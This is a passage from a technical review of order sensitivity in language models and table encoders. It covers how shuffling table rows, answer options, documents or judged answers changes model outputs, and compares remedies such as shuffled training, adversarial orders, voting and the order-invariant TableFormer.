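The newest model in these shuffle tests is GPT-5, released in 2025, so the results don't measure how sensitive the much stronger models of late 2026 are. High accuracy also limits how many answers can change. GPT-5 scored 94% on the TabFact questions in MMTU, and a model that averages 94% over two orders can change at most 12% of its verdicts. But GPT-5 scored only about 70% on MMTU as a whole, which leaves much more room for changes. Newer models can still be sensitive to order in other tasks. For example, GPT-6.1-sol changed 10% of its multiple-choice answers when the options were reversed.

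A model can avoid part of the problem by querying a table with code instead of reading every cell. The SQL query `SELECT MAX(Length) FROM songs` returns the same result whatever order the rows are in. Xing and colleagues attribute reasoning models' better performance on MMTU partly to their coding skills and their ability to break a large table into smaller parts.

Order can still affect the result if the model reads a few sample rows before writing the query, or if the query depends on row order. For example, a query that ends with `LIMIT 1` but doesn't sort the rows returns whichever row the database reaches first. A fair test of such a system would shuffle the stored table as well as the sample in the prompt, and compare the queries and the final answers.

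## Do lists of options, documents and compared answers show the same effect?

A list has only one order to change, and each item usually makes sense on its own. Unlike moving cells in a table, moving an answer option or a document can't separate a value from its header. If models still change their answers when a list is reordered, the difficulty of reading a grid can't be the only cause of order sensitivity.

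### A favourite place or a favourite letter

Answer options have labels, which table rows usually lack. The option labelled A is also the first option, so a model that often picks it may favour either the letter or the position. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tried to separate the two. They tested 20 language models and found that moving the correct answer had large effects on accuracy. Moving every correct MMLU answer to A raised Llama-30B's accuracy from 53.1% to 68.2%, while moving them all to D lowered it to 41.2%.

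They then shuffled the option letters, so that a list might read B, D, A, C from top to bottom. This kept a preference for a position from looking like a preference for a letter. The standard deviation of GPT-3.5 Turbo's recall across the options barely changed, from 5.5 to 5.1 points. When they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option, the standard deviation fell to 1.0. Both results suggest that this model mainly favoured certain letters.

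Other models also preferred certain positions. When the option letters were removed, Llama-30B and Falcon-40B still had a clear imbalance, and Llama-2-70B's grew slightly on MMLU. Without letters, Zheng and colleagues had to compare the probabilities of the full option texts for the open models, so the new method may account for part of the change in imbalance.

Labelling options with letters can weaken a model's preference for a position. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) studied models that write multiple-choice questions. Llama models tended to put the correct answer at A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models at B, and Gemini models at B or C. When the options had no letters, the models put the correct answer first more often. The results for unlabelled lists are more relevant to tables, since few tables label their rows with letters.

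### How a model can be inconsistent without a favourite position

Reasoning before answering made Llama-3.1-8B's recall nearly equal across positions but left its flip rate near 54%. This is possible because a model can favour different positions on different questions.

Suppose a model answers four questions, each in four orders that put every option at every letter once. It always answers A to the first question, B to the second, C to the third and D to the fourth. Its flip rate is 100%, because it picks a different option each time the order changes. But it picks every letter equally often, and its recall is 25% whichever letter is correct, so the standard deviation of its recall is 0.

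*One Bias Score, Two Factors* gives an exact formula for a related measure, the standard deviation of how often a model picks each letter. If every option appears equally often at every letter, then

standard deviation of letter shares = flip rate × positional skew

The positional skew is the same standard deviation calculated only for the questions that flip. The other questions can't make the shares uneven, because the model picks the same option every time and that option visits each letter equally often. Here are two invented models with the same overall shares:

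| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 60% | 15% |
| Shares of A, B, C, D on questions that flip | 30, 25, 25, 20% | 45, 25, 25, 5% |
| Positional skew | 3.5 points | 14.1 points |
| Shares of A, B, C, D on all questions | 28, 25, 25, 22% | 28, 25, 25, 22% |
| Standard deviation on all questions | 2.1 points | 2.1 points |

Model X changes its answer four times as often as Model Y, but a count of their letters can't tell them apart.

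The difference matters when choosing a remedy. Zheng and colleagues proposed PriDe, which treats the probability a model gives each letter as the product of its bias toward that letter and the probability it gives the option's content. PriDe estimates the letter bias by rotating the options in a small sample of questions, then divides the model's probabilities on the other questions by that bias. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* tested PriDe on 41 open models and found that it lowered the positional skew by about a third but left the flip rate unchanged. The accuracy gap between the best and worst letter for the correct answer narrowed from 16.7 to 9.6 points.

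PriDe did not make model rankings more stable. On a given benchmark, reordering the options reversed the ranking of 15.4% of model pairs, both with and without the correction.

Most flips happen when a model is unsure. In the typical case, when a question that flipped was compared with one that didn't, the flipped question had the smaller gap between its two most probable options 85% of the time. This fits the earlier example of two table rows, where position could change the answer only when the content gave weak evidence.

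When a test uses only one order, a difference between questions can also look like position bias. Hanna and Feng had GPT-4.1 mini score each option separately, without showing it the other options or the letters. Its accuracy still seemed to depend on the letter. It was 77.4% when the correct answer was listed at D and at least 83.5% when it was listed elsewhere. The cause was options like "all of the above", which are hard to judge alone. In 37 of the 41 questions where such an option was correct, it was at D. Without these questions, accuracy at D was 82.6%.

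### Passages, documents and images

Paruchuri and colleagues compared several kinds of list in 18 models that can read both text and images. They asked each question in six orders. These are the flip rates, as percentages, for all 18 models on average and for three of the strongest:

| What moved | Average | Gemini-Pro 3.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 | ChatGPT 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer options | 36 | 11 | 13 | 9 |
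| Passages of evidence | 41 | 13 | 24 | 23 |
| Ranked documents | 26 | 8 | 11 | 26 |
| Images | 24 | 10 | 13 | 15 |
| Text and images together | 50 | 25 | 26 | 24 |

The rows come from different benchmarks with different scoring, so they don't show which kind of list is hardest. For some questions about passages and documents, a flip is any change in a short written answer, including a change of wording. For mixed text and images, another language model scores each answer as correct or incorrect.

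Paruchuri and colleagues also repeated the same order six times to measure how often answers change by chance. On medical questions with retrieved passages, Gemini-Pro 3.1 flipped its answer on 20% of questions when the order changed and 11% when it stayed the same. Gemini-Flash 3 flipped on 21% and 15%. On answer options from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, order accounted for about 51% to 75% of the flip rate. They ran this control only on the two Gemini models, so the flip rates of the other 16 models include an unknown amount of random variation.

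Average accuracy can make the effect look small. Li and colleagues put the one document with the answer at five different places among 20. In English, the accuracy gap between the best and worst places was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 2.1 points for GPT-5.2. As with answer options, a small gap doesn't show that a model gives the same answer wherever the document appears.

The order of documents can also carry information. A search engine usually puts the best match first, so a model that relies more on the first document when two disagree may be making reasonable use of the ranking. Shuffling the documents removes that information, so some of the resulting changes in the model's answers may not be mistakes. Stating in the prompt that the order is random, or printing a relevance score beside each document, would make the test fairer.

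Paruchuri and colleagues tried several remedies on the Gemini models, with 50 or 100 questions in each test. One prompt told the model to rewrite the evidence in a standard form before answering. On the medical passages, this lowered Gemini-Pro 3.1's flip rate from 30% to 18%, but Gemini-Flash 3's rose from 26% to 30%. The prompt made no difference to either model on mathematics questions with pictures. Adding a step in which the model reconciled several answers made things worse, and Pro's flip rate on the medical passages rose back to 29%. Telling the model to ignore order had little or no effect.

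Asking twice and answering only if both answers agree takes less compute. Across 26 combinations of model and dataset, this left about a fifth of the questions unanswered and raised accuracy on the rest to 64.8%, compared with 62.9% for a single attempt on all questions. It identifies some unreliable answers but doesn't make the model less sensitive to order.

### Counting across many items

The largest effects come from tasks in which the model must use every item. In *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) gave 15 models lists of 2,000 short texts and asked which of two labels, such as positive or negative sentiment, was more common. One label always applied to 1,100 texts and the other to 900. They used only texts that two of the models had labelled correctly when shown each text alone, and arranged each list in seven ways.

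Accuracy differed by at least 40 percentage points between the best and worst arrangements for each of the 15 models. The gap was 40 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 70 for GPT-5.4 nano and about 90 for Llama 4 Maverick. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.7 gave no valid answer in about 90% of runs or more, so their gaps are uninformative. For the other models, most arrangements had at most 30 runs, and choosing the best and worst after seeing the results exaggerates the gap somewhat. Still, models generally did best when the majority came first, and over half did worst when it was in the middle.

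This fits the advantage that the causal mask gives to early tokens, but a simpler explanation may be that the model often stops before it reaches the later items. Chen and colleagues read 222 reasoning traces, the text a model writes before its answer, from runs with wrong answers. In 72% of them, the model mainly went through items from the start of the list and usually stopped within the first 200.

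A model that counted only the first 200 items would always be right if the majority came first and always wrong if it came last. In a random order, it would be right about 92% of the time, because 200 random items usually have the same majority as the whole list. A test that used only random orders would therefore miss most of the problem. A model could make the same mistake on a table of customer reviews sorted by rating, where the first 200 rows might all be positive.

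Three prompts designed to make the models more thorough, including one that suggested counting in groups, brought no consistent improvement.

### Models that judge two answers

Developers often use one language model as a judge to pick the better of two answers from other models. Swapping the order of the answers should not change which one wins. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, using four judges and summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. They kept the summaries to nearly equal lengths because judges had preferred the longer one in 74% of decided comparisons. When the judges had to choose a winner, swapping the summaries changed the verdict for 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and on whether the article came before or after the summaries.

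A changed verdict means that the judge picked the same place twice. These are the percentages of pairs for which that happened:

| Judge | Article first: first place twice | Article first: second place twice | Article last: first place twice | Article last: second place twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3 | 1.0 | 7.2 | 25.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7 | 17.3 | 10.2 | 35.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4 | 11.7 | 8.4 | 40.2 |
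| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.3 | 5.9 | 11.3 | 12.3 |

In seven of the eight cases, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. The exception was GPT-4o-mini with the article first, which favoured the second summary while the other three judges favoured the first. So the favoured position can depend on both the judge and the prompt layout.

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, found that judges also differ in how strongly they favour a position. Their model splits a judge's verdict into a preference θ for one answer over the other and a preference β for the first position. The log-odds of choosing that answer are 2θ + 2β when it comes first and 2θ − 2β when it comes second. Averaging the two gives 2θ, and half their difference gives 2β. Testing only one order cannot separate θ from β.

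On pairs of news summaries, β was −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5. All three models favoured the summary shown second. If the two summaries are equally good, these values imply odds of about 1.2 to 1, 3 to 1 and 110 to 1 in its favour. When each pair was shown in both orders, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked whichever summary came second both times for 794 pairs, and whichever came first both times for one pair.

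Such a preference can distort a ranking. Suppose two models write equally good summaries, but one model's summary always comes first. With the article at the top, DeepSeek-V3.1 would pick whichever summary came first, in either order, for 52.3% of pairs and split the rest about evenly, so the model in first place would win about 76% of comparisons. Randomly choosing which summary comes first would remove this advantage on average, but many individual verdicts would still depend on the order.

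Keeping only verdicts that stay the same when the two summaries swap places leaves much less to rank. Zarei and colleagues looked at 800 sets of three summaries of the same article. Depending on the judge and layout, only 117 to 365 sets had a consistent winner for all three pairs. Within those sets, the verdicts almost never formed a cycle in which X beat Y, Y beat Z and Z beat X, so they did give sensible rankings.

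Judges may be especially sensitive to order because the answers they compare are often close in quality. A table lookup has one right cell, but two good summaries may differ too little in quality for a judge to prefer either. Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges then choose by position. Their evidence is mixed, because the summaries in pairs where the verdict changed with the order were barely more similar in wording than those in other pairs. However, similar wording is a poor measure of similar quality, since one wrong number can make a summary much worse.

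Stronger judges have the same problem. In *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, compared responses that differed in where an advertisement appeared, and could declare a tie. On average, 31.4% of their verdicts were inconsistent when the order of the responses was swapped. The most stable judge was inconsistent on 24.4%.

Allowing ties doesn't solve the problem by itself. When Zarei and colleagues added an "equal" option to the simple comparison, total disagreement between the two orders rose in six of eight cases, partly because judges declared a tie in one order and a winner in the other. The best results came from having the judge analyze each summary in writing, then compare them on four separate criteria with ties allowed. This gave less disagreement than a simple forced choice in seven of eight cases. For DeepSeek-V3.1 with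 the article first, disagreement fell from 53.2% to 18.1%. Much of the gain in consistency came from judges declining to choose, since they called 51% to 67% of comparisons equal in both orders and named the same winner in both in only 9% to 29%.

### Does reasoning before answering help?

Reasoning usually makes accuracy more even across positions. In Li and colleagues' tests on English MMLU questions, a prompt to think step by step reduced the accuracy gap between the best and worst answer letters from 12.1 to 2.7 points for Qwen3-235B and from 8.1 to 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4. The gap stayed at 3.6 points for GPT-5.2 and rose from 1.6 to 3.4 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The benefit was also less reliable in other languages. Even with step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese.

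Li and colleagues conclude that models trained to reason at length are nearly immune to position bias, but these models' individual answers may still change with the order. The strongest models in Paruchuri and colleagues' tests reasoned before answering, and even the best of them changed its answer on 13% of questions on average when the order changed.

The effect of reasoning on flip rates varies between models. In Hanna and Feng's tests on MMLU, reasoning lowered the flip rate of GPT-4.1 mini from 20.3% to 13.1% and raised its accuracy from 81.8% to 89.1%. Part of this drop probably came from the higher accuracy, which leaves fewer questions that can flip. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy rose by only a point and the flip rate rose slightly, from 31.2% to 33.8%.

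More reasoning seems to help most on hard questions. When Paruchuri and colleagues raised Gemini-Pro 3.1's reasoning limit from about 1,000 to 24,000 tokens, its flip rate on medical passages fell from 41% to 28%. On the easier MMLU-Pro questions, the rate stayed between 8% and 12% whatever the limit.

For long lists, it also matters whether the reasoning covers every item. In Chen and colleagues' counting task, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's reasoning mentioned fewer than a quarter of the items in 132 of 179 valid runs, and 71% of those 132 runs gave the right answer. In the 18 runs where the reasoning mentioned every item, the answer was always right. Raising the output limit from 20,000 to 100,000 tokens let the model finish many more runs, but its accuracy still depended heavily on the order of the list.

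## Can shuffled training data or averaging over orders remove the effect?

Developers can try to reduce a model's order sensitivity without changing its architecture. They can train it on many orders, or run it on several orders and combine the answers. The simplest approach is to shuffle the training tables so that position no longer helps predict the answer.

### Shuffled copies of training tables

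Yang and colleagues made 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 shuffled versions of every table in SQA's training set, moving whole rows and columns and updating the location of the correct cells. Each pass through the data used the versions from one shuffle, and the next pass used another. They then tested TAPAS on the original and shuffled test tables:

| Shuffled versions per training table | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | VP |
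|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.1% | 57.4% | 14.0% |
| 1 | 63.4% | 63.4% | 9.9% |
| 2 | 64.6% | 64.5% | 8.4% |
| 4 | 65.1% | 65.0% | 8.1% |
| 8 | 65.1% | 64.3% | 7.2% |
| 16 | 62.4% | 62.2% | 7.0% |

One shuffled version was enough to eliminate the accuracy drop, but 9.9% of the answers still changed between correct and incorrect, about half in each direction.

Average accuracy can recover while individual answers still depend on order. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in a share p of all orders. If training has removed the original order's advantage, the model's expected accuracy on this question is p both before and after a shuffle. But the chance that the shuffle changes its answer between correct and incorrect is 2p(1 − p), which is zero only if p is 0 or 1. This chance is at most one half, so a VP of 7% implies that order affects whether the model is right on at least 14% of questions.

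Shuffled training also favours consistency only weakly on close calls, which are the questions most likely to flip. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.60 in one order and 0.45 in another. It picks the right answer the first time and the wrong one the second, and its average cross-entropy loss is 0.655. Giving the correct answer a probability of 0.525 in both orders would make the model consistent, but would lower the loss only to 0.644.

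Accuracy fell when Yang and colleagues went from 8 to 16 versions of each table. They suspect that seeing the same table with so many different row and column ids confused the model, but they did not test this. Even 16 versions are a tiny sample of the 435 million possible orders of a table with ten data rows and five columns, and good results on the sampled orders don't guarantee good results on the rest. The order-blind TableFormer reached 66.7% accuracy, higher than any TAPAS model trained on shuffled tables.

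### Training against the worst order

Random shuffles often produce orders that the model already handles well. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *PEARL*, train a second network to find difficult orders instead. They apply this to demonstrations, the solved examples that a prompt gives before a new question. Each training step works as follows:

1. The second network, called P-Net, reads the demonstrations and the new question and produces a vector for each demonstration.
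2. P-Net compares these vectors in pairs to fill a grid of numbers. A high number in row i and column j is meant to show that swapping demonstrations i and j would make the task harder.
3. The software adds random noise to the grid and turns it into a soft permutation, as in the gradient search for harmful table orders, with settings that keep it close to a real one.
4. The language model answers the question with the reordered demonstrations. P-Net's weights change to increase the model's loss, and the model's weights then change to reduce it.

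The full objective is

min over θ, max over φ: L(θ, φ) − βH(φ)

Here θ are the language model's weights and φ are P-Net's. L is the language model's average loss on the orders that P-Net proposes. The term βH is the same kind of entropy penalty as in the search for harmful table orders. The developer discards P-Net after training, so answering a question still takes one run.

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 1,950 examples from 13 tasks, then tested it on four other tasks with every possible order of the demonstrations. The scores measure overlap with the wording of a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100:

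| Demonstrations | Ordinary training: average | Ordinary training: worst order | Random shuffling: average | Random shuffling: worst order | PEARL: average | PEARL: worst order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.3 | 49.4 | 57.5 | 48.6 | 62.9 | 56.4 |
| 3 | 57.8 | 38.3 | 56.1 | 39.7 | 63.1 | 46.9 |
| 4 | 59.7 | 30.6 | 57.7 | 31.8 | 63.1 | 39.6 |

With four demonstrations, random shuffling raised the worst-order score by only 1.2 points and lowered the average by 2. PEARL raised the worst-order score by 9 points and the average by 3.4. Chen and colleagues suggest that PEARL improved the average because a strong model learns more from difficult orders than from random ones.

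Most of the sensitivity remained, however. With four demonstrations, the gap between the average and worst-order scores was 29.1 points after ordinary training and 23.5 after PEARL. Worst-order scores also fall from two to four demonstrations partly because the worst is taken from 24 possible orders instead of 2.

PEARL came closer to invariance in a simpler test, in which a small GPT-2 model learned from scratch to infer a linear function from examples. With five examples, ordinary training gave an average error of 1.28 and a worst-order error of 5.03, while PEARL gave 0.87 and 1.33. The GPT-2 model trained for 500,000 steps, compared with 246 for Llama-3-8B, which may partly explain why PEARL came closer here.

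Even long training would not provide a guarantee, because P-Net can miss the worst order. A model can also have a low loss on the worst order and still give different answers for different orders. A version for tables would be harder to train, since P-Net would have to choose a row order and a column order together.

### Rewarding agreement

Neither random shuffling nor PEARL directly compares a model's answers under two orders. *PACT* (2026), a training method for models that answer with a single token, adds a penalty for disagreement. If p and q are the model's probabilities for the possible answers under two arrangements of the same question, and m is their average, the penalty is

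½KL(p‖m) + ½KL(q‖m)

KL is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The penalty is zero if p and q are the same and cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. Computing it doesn't require the correct answer, so a developer could apply it to unlabelled questions. But the penalty is also small when the model's choice flips between answers with similar probabilities. For example, it is only about 0.011 when one answer's probability changes from 0.60 to 0.45, although the model's choice flips.

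Training can also reward a model for choosing the same answer when the order changes. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) does this with a modified form of GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. Standard GRPO samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above that prompt's average. If a judge is always right when the better answer comes first and always wrong when it comes second, all its responses to the same prompt get the same score. None is above average, so the model learns nothing from them.

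Zheng and colleagues solve this by comparing each response with the average over all the orders they sample for a question. In the example, the correct responses are now above the average and the wrong ones are below it. For four-option questions, they use the four rotations (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC) and one reversal (DCBA).

They also add a reward for agreement. On a multiple-choice question, a response gets 1 point if it is correct and loses 1 if it is wrong. It then gains another point if it matches the most common answer across the orders and loses one if it doesn't. When the most common answer is wrong, a response that gives it scores −1 + 1 = 0 and a correct response scores 1 − 1 = 0, so the two main rewards no longer favour the correct response.

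The method still improved consistency. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot responses to compare, Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning before it answered, gave the same verdict in both orders for 68.2% of pairs. This rose to 80.6% with ordinary GRPO and 88.0% with the modified version, so ordinary GRPO, which does not reward agreement, accounted for more than half of the gain. On TinyMMLU, a 100-question version of MMLU, the model trained with the modified version gave its most common answer in an average of 81.9% of the 24 orders, compared with 77.9% after ordinary GRPO. Their accuracy was similar, at 67.9% and 67.3%. Training on all 24 orders instead of five raised majority-vote accuracy from 75% to 77% but took nearly five times the compute.

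The trained model was less consistent under some rearrangements not used in training. During training, the answers moved while each position kept its letter. On PreferenceBench, another set of response pairs, the model gave the same verdict 87.2% of the time under this kind of swap, but 66.9% when the answers moved with their letters and 62.8% when only the letters moved. A table model trained on shuffled rows might similarly remain sensitive to shuffled columns.

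### Distillation after a structural change

Training can also restore accuracy after a structural change has made the model nearly insensitive to order. Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026), in *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested this on three models that read text and images. They gave every item in a list the same starting position id and, in most tests, stopped the items from attending to one another.

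They then trained each modified model to match the answer probabilities of its unmodified version, a process called distillation. This took about 1,600 questions and changed only small added matrices in the attention layers. The training used each question's original order only, so the consistency came from the structure. The table shows average accuracy and adversarial-order accuracy, in percentages, across eight tests that reordered options, images, demonstrations, or an image and its question:

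| Model | Original: average | Original: adversarial | Vote over all orders | Modified and distilled: average | Modified and distilled: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 57.1 | 44.3 | 56.9 | 56.4 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 66.4 | 56.6 | 67.2 | 72.4 | 71.6 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 66.3 | 58.9 | 65.8 | 69.7 | 69.2 |

On average across the three models, the structural change alone raised adversarial-order accuracy from 53.3% to 62.5% and barely changed average accuracy. Distillation then raised both by about 3 points. The final models gave the same answer in every order on 98.2% of questions, up from 73.2%. Rounding errors probably explain much of the remaining inconsistency, because in a smaller test with more precise arithmetic, LLaVA's predictions agreed in every order even before distillation.

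InternVL's average accuracy rose only because of one of the eight tests, which had just 153 questions, each about two images of books. Accuracy on that test rose from 52.9% to 80.4%. Without it, InternVL's average would have been 68.2% both before and after. Its adversarial-order accuracy, however, improved in all eight tests.

### Voting over orders

A model can also answer the same question with its options in several orders, with the majority answer taken as final. A vote over all k! orders of k options is permutation invariant if the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt and the tie-breaking rule doesn't depend on the original order. This is because the model receives the same k! prompts whatever the original order. Egressy and Stühmer break ties at random, so a tied question can still get different answers on different runs. Cheng and colleagues avoid this by breaking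 ties with a fixed rule.

Testing every order takes 24 runs with four options and 120 with five. Egressy and Stühmer tried only 24 of the 120 orders on a benchmark with five options, so their vote was not guaranteed to be invariant to option order.

Voting raises accuracy only if the correct answer tends to be the most common one. It raised the accuracy of Egressy and Stühmer's fine-tuned Gemma 2B on ARC-Challenge from 55.2% to 58.9%. On PIQA, where each question has two options, accuracy stayed at 84.1%. With only two orders, the model either gives the same answer twice or gives one right and one wrong answer. Breaking these ties at random gives, on average, the same accuracy as a single run in a random order.

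A model can gain no accuracy from averaging over orders and still be sensitive to order. *PACT* uses the accuracy gained by averaging four orders to measure the bias that training failed to remove, since an invariant model would gain nothing. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, however, voting slightly lowered LLaVA's accuracy, even though its answers changed with the order on 36% of questions.

Rotations are cheaper, at k runs for k options. Each option appears in each place once, so if a model's log score for an option is the sum of a content part and a place part, averaging the log scores over the rotations cancels any advantage of place. But rotations keep the same neighbours next to each other, apart from the two ends, so they can't cancel effects that depend on which option follows which. A vote over rotations can therefore depend on the starting order, as this invented example with three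 options shows:

| Starting order | Answers under the three rotations | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| XYZ | XYZ: X; YZX: X; ZXY: Y | X |
| XZY | XZY: Z; ZYX: Z; YXZ: X | Z |

Tables have far too many orders to run the model on all of them, so a developer would have to sample some at random. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 60% of a table's orders and gives the same wrong answer in the other 40%. A majority vote over 5 random orders is right 68% of the time, and a vote over 25 is right 85% of the time. Two separate votes over 25 random orders each would still disagree 26% of the time.

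### Why tabular foundation models average over column orders

Averaging over sampled orders is already common in tabular foundation models, which are transformers that predict labels for new table rows from labelled rows given as context, without further training. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson et al., 2026) found that several of these models largely ignore row order, but that reordering a dataset's columns could change accuracy by up to 8 percentage points. TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2, for example, use position information to tell columns apart. Averaging predictions over several column orders reduces the effect, but each order needs another run and the result is only approximately invariant.

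Biloš and colleagues removed these two models' column position information with almost no loss of benchmark accuracy. This made the models exactly invariant to some reorderings, such as moving the last column to the front in TabICLv2. Another model, Mitra, has no column position information by design. Biloš and colleagues argue that with invariant models, developers could average over separately trained models instead of column orders.

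The order in which a model numbers the possible labels can also affect its predictions. Biloš and colleagues removed this effect by asking a separate yes-or-no question about each label. This takes C runs for C labels, far fewer than the C! needed to vote over every order, and it made the predictions agree on every dataset they tested.

### Swapping the answers that a judge compares

For a judge that compares two answers, a vote over all orders takes only two runs. Developers often run both orders and call the result a tie if the verdicts disagree. This stops the final result from depending on the order, but it doesn't improve the judge's ability to tell which answer is better.

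*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) separates a judge's preference from its position effect, much as *BayesJudge* does, but gives each answer its own score s. The log-odds that the judge prefers answer i to answer j are sᵢ − sⱼ + b when i comes first and sᵢ − sⱼ − b when it comes second, where b is the position effect. If the judge always gives the more probable verdict, its verdicts in the two orders disagree whenever the scores differ by less than the size of b. Counting these disagreements as ties therefore produces many ties when the position effect is strong, even between answers that the judge scores quite differently. This rule would make ties of all 794 pairs for which Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second summary in both orders.

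Averaging the two probabilities keeps more information but still distorts the judge's preference. Suppose the difference in scores is 1 and b is 3. The judge prefers answer i with a probability of 98% when it comes first and 12% when it comes second. The average is 55%, but without the position effect the probability would be 73%. Averaging still favours the right answer in this pair, but it understates the preference by an amount that varies between judges and pairs. Cai and colleagues therefore estimate b and remove it before they combine verdicts into a ranking.

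A judge's position bias, b, can sometimes be estimated without showing any pair in both orders. Suppose the judge sees X before Y, Y before Z, and Z before X. Adding the three log-odds gives (s_X − s_Y + b) + (s_Y − s_Z + b) + (s_Z − s_X + b) = 3b, because the scores, s, cancel out. This assumes that b is the same for every pair, which may not hold if the judge relies more on position for some kinds of answers. A judge with no position bias can still disagree with people about which answer is better, so Cai and colleagues also use a limited number of human comparisons to adjust the scores.

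### Comparing the remedies

Of these remedies, which leave the architecture unchanged, only a vote over all orders guarantees a consistent answer, but it takes too much computation for all but the smallest tables. The training methods add no computation per question after training, which matters if a model will answer many questions.

| Remedy | Guarantee | Training cost | Runs per question | Accuracy |
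|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled training data | None; TAPAS still had a VP of at least 7% | Little more than ordinary fine-tuning | 1 | TAPAS gained 1 to 4 points on the original tables; Llama-3-8B's average score fell by 2 with four demonstrations |
| Training against the worst order (PEARL) | None; a gap of 23.5 points remained with four demonstrations | A second network must train alongside the model | 1 | Llama-3-8B's average score rose by 3.4 with four demonstrations |
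| Rewarding agreement (modified GRPO) | None | Responses to five orders of each four-option question | 1 | Llama-3.1-8B gained 0.6 points over ordinary GRPO on TinyMMLU |
| Vote over all orders | Yes, apart from ties and random variation | None | k!, or k with rotations, which lose the guarantee | From a loss of 0.5 points for InternVL to a gain of 3.7 for Gemma 2B on ARC-Challenge |

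## How can a table encoder be built so that row and column order cannot matter?

TableFormer, the model in the shuffle tests that is unaffected by row and column order, uses relations between tokens instead of numbered positions to identify which values belong together. Its input shows that "Screwed Up" and 5:02 are in the same row, but not whether that row is first or second.

Yang and colleagues made TableFormer by changing TAPAS in three ways:

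1. They removed the row and column ids.
2. They replaced the global ids with per-cell ids. The two words of "Ghetto Queen" have ids 0 and 1 wherever the song is listed.
3. They added an attention bias to every attention score, a learned number that depends on how the two tokens are related.

The token, segment and rank vectors stay the same as in TAPAS.

### Thirteen relations

The attention scores before the softmax are

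A = QKᵀ/√d + B

The entry of B for tokens i and j is the number the model has learned for the relation of i to j. There are 13 relations, and every attention head in every layer has its own 13 numbers. The grid below shows the relations in the song table if each cell is one token. Each row of the grid is the token that attends, and each column is the token it attends to.

| | Question | Title | Length | Screwed Up | 5:02 | Ghetto Queen | 5:00 |
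|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | sentence to sentence | sentence to header | sentence to header | sentence to cell | sentence to cell | sentence to cell | sentence to cell |
| Title | header to sentence | same header | other header | header to its cell | none | header to its cell | none |
| Length | header to sentence | other header | same header | none | header to its cell | none | header to its cell |
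| Screwed Up | cell to sentence | cell to its header | none | same cell | same row | same column | none |
| 5:02 | cell to sentence | none | cell to its header | same row | same cell | none | same column |
| Ghetto Queen | cell to sentence | cell to its header | none | same column | none | same cell | same row |
| 5:00 | cell to sentence | none | cell to its header | none | same column | same row | same cell |

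Even this small table uses all 13 relations. "None" is a relation too, with its own learned number, so 5:02 can still attend to "Ghetto Queen".

A bias of b multiplies a token's unnormalised attention weight by eᵇ. Suppose 5:02 has the same content score with both titles, and one head has learned a bias of 2 for "same row" and 0 for "none". In that head, 5:02 attends about 7.4 times as much to "Screwed Up" as to "Ghetto Queen". Another head could do the same for columns.

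### Why a shuffle cannot change the answer

The proof extends the earlier argument that attention without position information is equivariant. Let P be the permutation matrix that describes how a shuffle of whole rows and columns moves the tokens.

1. Each token keeps its content, segment, rank and per-cell id, so its input vector stays the same. The input X becomes PX.
2. The queries and keys become PQ and PK, so QKᵀ becomes PQKᵀPᵀ. Two cells that shared a row or column still share it, and each cell still has the same header. B therefore becomes PBPᵀ, and A becomes PAPᵀ.
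3. As in the earlier argument, the layer's output becomes P softmax(A)V, which is the old output in the new order.

The rest of each layer processes tokens separately, so the same argument applies to every layer. The shuffle therefore doesn't change any token's final vector, and each cell gets the same score. TableFormer judges whether a statement is true or false using the vector of the marker at the start of the input, which also stays the same.

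The second step would fail with a causal mask, because the mask depends on token positions and stays the same when the tokens move. TableFormer, like TAPAS, has no causal mask.

The proof also assumes that the whole table fits into the input. If the software cuts off a table that is too long, row order determines which rows the model receives.

On SQA, the results match the proof almost exactly. The last two columns show how many percentage points TableFormer scored above the corresponding version of TAPAS:

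| TableFormer version | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | VP | Lead before | Lead after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0.2% | 5.6 | 9.3 |
| Large | 70.3% | 70.3% | 0.1% | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| Base, extra pretraining | 69.4% | 69.3% | 0.1% | 1.9 | 8.3 |
| Large, extra pretraining | 72.4% | 72.3% | 0.1% | 1.8 | 6.2 |

The remaining changes come from tables with duplicate columns. TableFormer gives matching cells in these columns the same score, so it picks one arbitrarily, but the benchmark accepts only one of them. On TabFact, all four versions of TableFormer had the same accuracy before and after the shuffle.

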